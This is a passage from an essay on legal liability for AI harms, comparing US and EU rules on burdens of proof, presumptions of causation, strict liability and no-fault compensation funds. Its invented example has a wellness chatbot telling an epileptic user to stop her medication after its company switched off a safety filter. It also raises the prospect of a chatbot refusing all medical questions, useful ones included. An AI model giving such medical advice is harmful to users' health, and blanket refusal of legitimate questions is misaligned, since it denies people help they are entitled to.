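Another California statute, *AB 316*, does affect lawsuits. It bars a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from defending itself on the ground that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". Anthropic could not, for example, answer a claim by saying that Mythos 5 chose its own target. The company could still dispute causation and foreseeability in other ways, so the law removes one defense but creates no presumption.

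The AI LEAD Act, a bill in Congress, would create a federal product liability claim for AI systems. Under the version on Congress.wiki, a claimant alleging defective design would have to prove that "a reasonable alternative design" would have reduced or avoided the foreseeable risks, and that the defect was a proximate cause of the harm. This is nearly the opposite of Article 10 and harder on plaintiffs than *Barker*, which makes a California manufacturer justify its design once the plaintiff has proved causation. Plaintiffs would benefit mainly because the bill would settle that AI systems are products. It does not appear to have passed either chamber, and it will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress acts.

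### Haft and fault that leaves no evidence

American courts sometimes shift the burden of proof without a statute. The leading California example, which the Raines might cite, is the state Supreme Court's *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970), but the details of the opinion make it hard to extend. A guest saw Morris Haft and his five-year-old son playing on rafts in an otherwise empty motel pool. Half an hour later, the guest found both at the bottom of the deep end.

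The law required the motel to provide either a lifeguard or a sign saying there was none. The motel provided neither, and argued that a sign would have made no difference because anyone could see that there was no lifeguard. The court held that a pool owner who provided neither had to answer for the missing lifeguard, not just the missing sign, which made the causal case much stronger.

The court then placed the burden of disproving causation on the motel, for two reasons. The known facts strongly suggested that a competent lifeguard would have saved the pair. A lifeguard would also have been a witness, so the lack of evidence was "a direct and foreseeable result" of the motel's own negligence. The court compared the case with that of two careless hunters, only one of whom could have hit the victim, where California had also put the burden on the defendants. The jury had found for the motel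 without knowing that the burden had shifted, so the court ordered a new trial.

In *Haft*, the evidence never existed because there was no lifeguard. *Galanek v. Wismar* (1999) comes closer to destruction of evidence. A lawyer carelessly failed to preserve a car that his client blamed for her injuries. She could no longer prove her case against the carmaker, so a California appeals court made the lawyer prove that she would have lost that case anyway.

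The Supreme Court of California refused to go further in *Saelzler v. Advanced Group 400* (2001). Three men attacked a Federal Express courier in the afternoon at a 300-unit apartment complex with a long record of crime. The owners had guards at night but usually not by day, and the gates were often broken. The attackers were never caught and might have been tenants with keys, so the courier could not show that they were trespassers whom a locked gate would have kept out.

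By four votes to three, the court held that even a "flagrant failure" of security would not shift the burden of proving causation, because owners might then pay for harm they had not caused. One dissenter called the result a nearly insurmountable barrier for victims of crimes that better security should have prevented. The majority accepted that a missing lock or fence can be a provable cause, but was much more doubtful about a lack of extra patrols in a large open complex. By that reasoning, causation would be easier to prove for an unsealed test network than for sparse monitoring of a chatbot.

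### A chatbot with missing logs

An invented case shows how much these rules matter. Marta has epilepsy and takes a daily tablet to prevent seizures. In 2028 she starts using a wellness chatbot released in 2027. She stops taking the tablets, has a seizure on the stairs and breaks her hip. She says the chatbot told her the tablets were unnecessary. The app deletes all conversations after seven days, so neither she nor the company has a copy. The chatbot had a filter that blocked advice to stop prescribed medicine, but the company had turned it off because it interrupted harmless questions.

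Under the ordinary test, the untaken precaution is leaving the filter on. Keeping the logs does not count, because a log would not have prevented the seizure. Suppose the evidence, mainly her memory and her sister's, makes it 60 percent likely that the chatbot gave the advice. Suppose also that if it did, there is a 70 percent chance that she would have kept taking the tablets had the filter blocked the advice. The combined probability is 0.6 × 0.7, or 42 percent, so she loses.

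She could ask an American court to shift the burden because the records are gone, but *Haft* fits her case poorly. The motel's single omission removed both the protection and the witness, while here the missing filter and the missing logs are separate. A federal judge can tell jurors to presume that lost electronic records were unfavorable to the company, but only if the company deleted them intending to keep them from her. Routinely deleting records after seven days, before anyone complained, would not qualify.

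Under the Directive, the company's failure to produce the logs doesn't trigger the presumption in Article 10(2)(a) either, because they were no longer at its disposal. A logging requirement, if one applied, would probably not help her under Article 10(2)(b), because its purpose is to trace failures, not to prevent seizures. But the company still has its settings and test results. If it discloses them and they show that the chatbot told users to stop prescribed medicine in 30 of 100 test conversations without the filter and in none with it, the court could find a defect. If the company refuses to disclose them, the court must presume a defect.

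A seizure after stopping epilepsy medicine is the sort of harm one would expect from this defect. If the judge agrees, the judge must presume the causal link under Article 10(3), and the company must disprove it. Pharmacy records showing that Marta had stopped collecting her tablets a month before she installed the app would probably be enough to disprove it. Without such evidence Marta wins, although she lost on the same facts under the ordinary test. If the judge thinks the harm is not typical, Marta has to rely on Article 10(4), and the result depends on whether 42 percent counts as "likely".

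Suppose 100 users are in Marta's position, each with a €100,000 claim, and the logs would show that the chatbot gave the advice to 60 of them. Those 60 could then each prove causation with a probability of 70 percent.

| | Company keeps the logs | Company deletes the logs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test | Pays 60 claims, €6 million | Pays nothing |
| Article 10(3) presumption | Pays 60 claims, €6 million | Pays 100 claims, €10 million |

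Deleting the logs saves the company €6 million under the ordinary test and costs it €4 million under the presumption. Neither rule makes the company's liability equal to the harm it actually caused, which is about 42 injuries or €4.2 million.

### For and against presumptions

The best argument for presumptions is probably that they give companies an incentive to keep records, and it applies mainly to evidence the companies control. In a draft quoted by the National Law Review, the Directive's drafters relied on the related point that manufacturers are "better informed than the injured person". For example, a developer can test its model with and without a filter, while a user would struggle to find out which settings were on.

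Presumptions of causation help claimants less when the missing safeguard would have worked less than half the time. If replays show that it would have prevented 40 percent of the injuries, the developer may be able to use that figure to rebut the presumption in every case. Shifting the burden of proof changes the result when evidence is missing or evenly balanced, but a developer with good replay data has plenty of evidence. Awarding damages for a lost chance would address this problem more directly.

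The main objection, raised in *Saelzler*, is that defendants will pay for harm they did not cause. In the invented case, the company that deletes its logs pays for 58 injuries that would have happened anyway. This also affects other people. The majority in *Saelzler* worried that poor tenants' rents would rise, and a chatbot company might raise its prices or refuse every question about medicine, including useful ones. Keeping logs also creates a privacy risk, because they contain intimate conversations that hackers or employees might read. The Directive leaves EU data protection law in place, so a company may have to delete records it would need for its defence.

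A presumption is hardest to justify when neither side could have had the evidence. If a law presumed that a police report would have prevented the Tumbler Ridge shooting, OpenAI would have to prove what officers, a judge and the shooter would have done. It could not prove this any more easily than the victims could, so the outcome would depend on the presumption alone. The withdrawn AI Liability Directive would have avoided much of this difficulty by presuming only the link between the company's fault and the system's output.

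### Strict liability and no-fault compensation

Legislators could instead change what a victim has to prove. Each alternative removes some questions but keeps at least one about causation.

| Rule | What the victim no longer has to prove | Comparison that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Nothing | The same events with careful conduct |
| Strict liability for defects | Carelessness | The same events with a safe product |
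| Strict liability for operating a system | Carelessness and defect | The same events without the system |
| No-fault fund | Carelessness, defect and who was responsible | Whether the injury is of a kind the fund covers |

In 2020, the European Parliament asked for strict liability for operators of high-risk AI systems, combined with compulsory insurance. In its 2022 proposal, the Commission promised only to review the idea five years after the new rules took effect.

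That rule would work well for a robotaxi collision. The pedestrian in San Francisco would only have to separate the injuries the Nissan caused from those the Cruise car caused, and nobody would need to study the car's software settings. It would have helped the Benavides family less, because they would still have had to show that McGee would have watched the road in a car without Autopilot, the point Tesla contested most. The comparison could be harder for a chatbot, because removing the chatbot from the user's life changes much more than making its filter stricter.

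No-fault funds avoid most of these comparisons. Since 1974, New Zealand has compensated people injured in accidents regardless of who was at fault, and in return they generally cannot sue for compensation. Officials still have to decide whether an injury came from an accident or an illness. The US vaccine injury program uses a table that lists injuries and time limits. If someone has a severe allergic reaction within four hours of certain vaccines, the vaccine is presumed to have caused it. People whose injuries are not on the table have to prove that the vaccine caused them.

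A similar table could cover injuries from contact with a robotaxi. Suicides among chatbot users would be much harder to include, because most are unrelated to the chatbot. The worldwide suicide rate is about 9 per 100,000 people a year. If ChatGPT has 700 million users who die by suicide at that rate, there would be about 63,000 such deaths a year even if the chatbot had no effect on anyone. A fund that paid for every suicide among users would mostly compensate for deaths the chatbot did not cause. To pay only for the deaths it did cause, the fund would have to decide whether the chatbot caused each one, which is the same question the court faces in the Raine case.

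The Directive lets member states use compensation funds when victims cannot recover from anyone, for example because the company is insolvent, but says these should preferably not be publicly funded. A flat levy gives companies little financial reason to improve their safeguards. Raising the levy with the number of injuries linked to each company's products would give them one, but setting it fairly requires estimating how many of those injuries the products caused. That estimate requires a fleet-wide comparison like the one NHTSA needed for Autopilot, with data on how often the same injuries happen to people who do not use the product.
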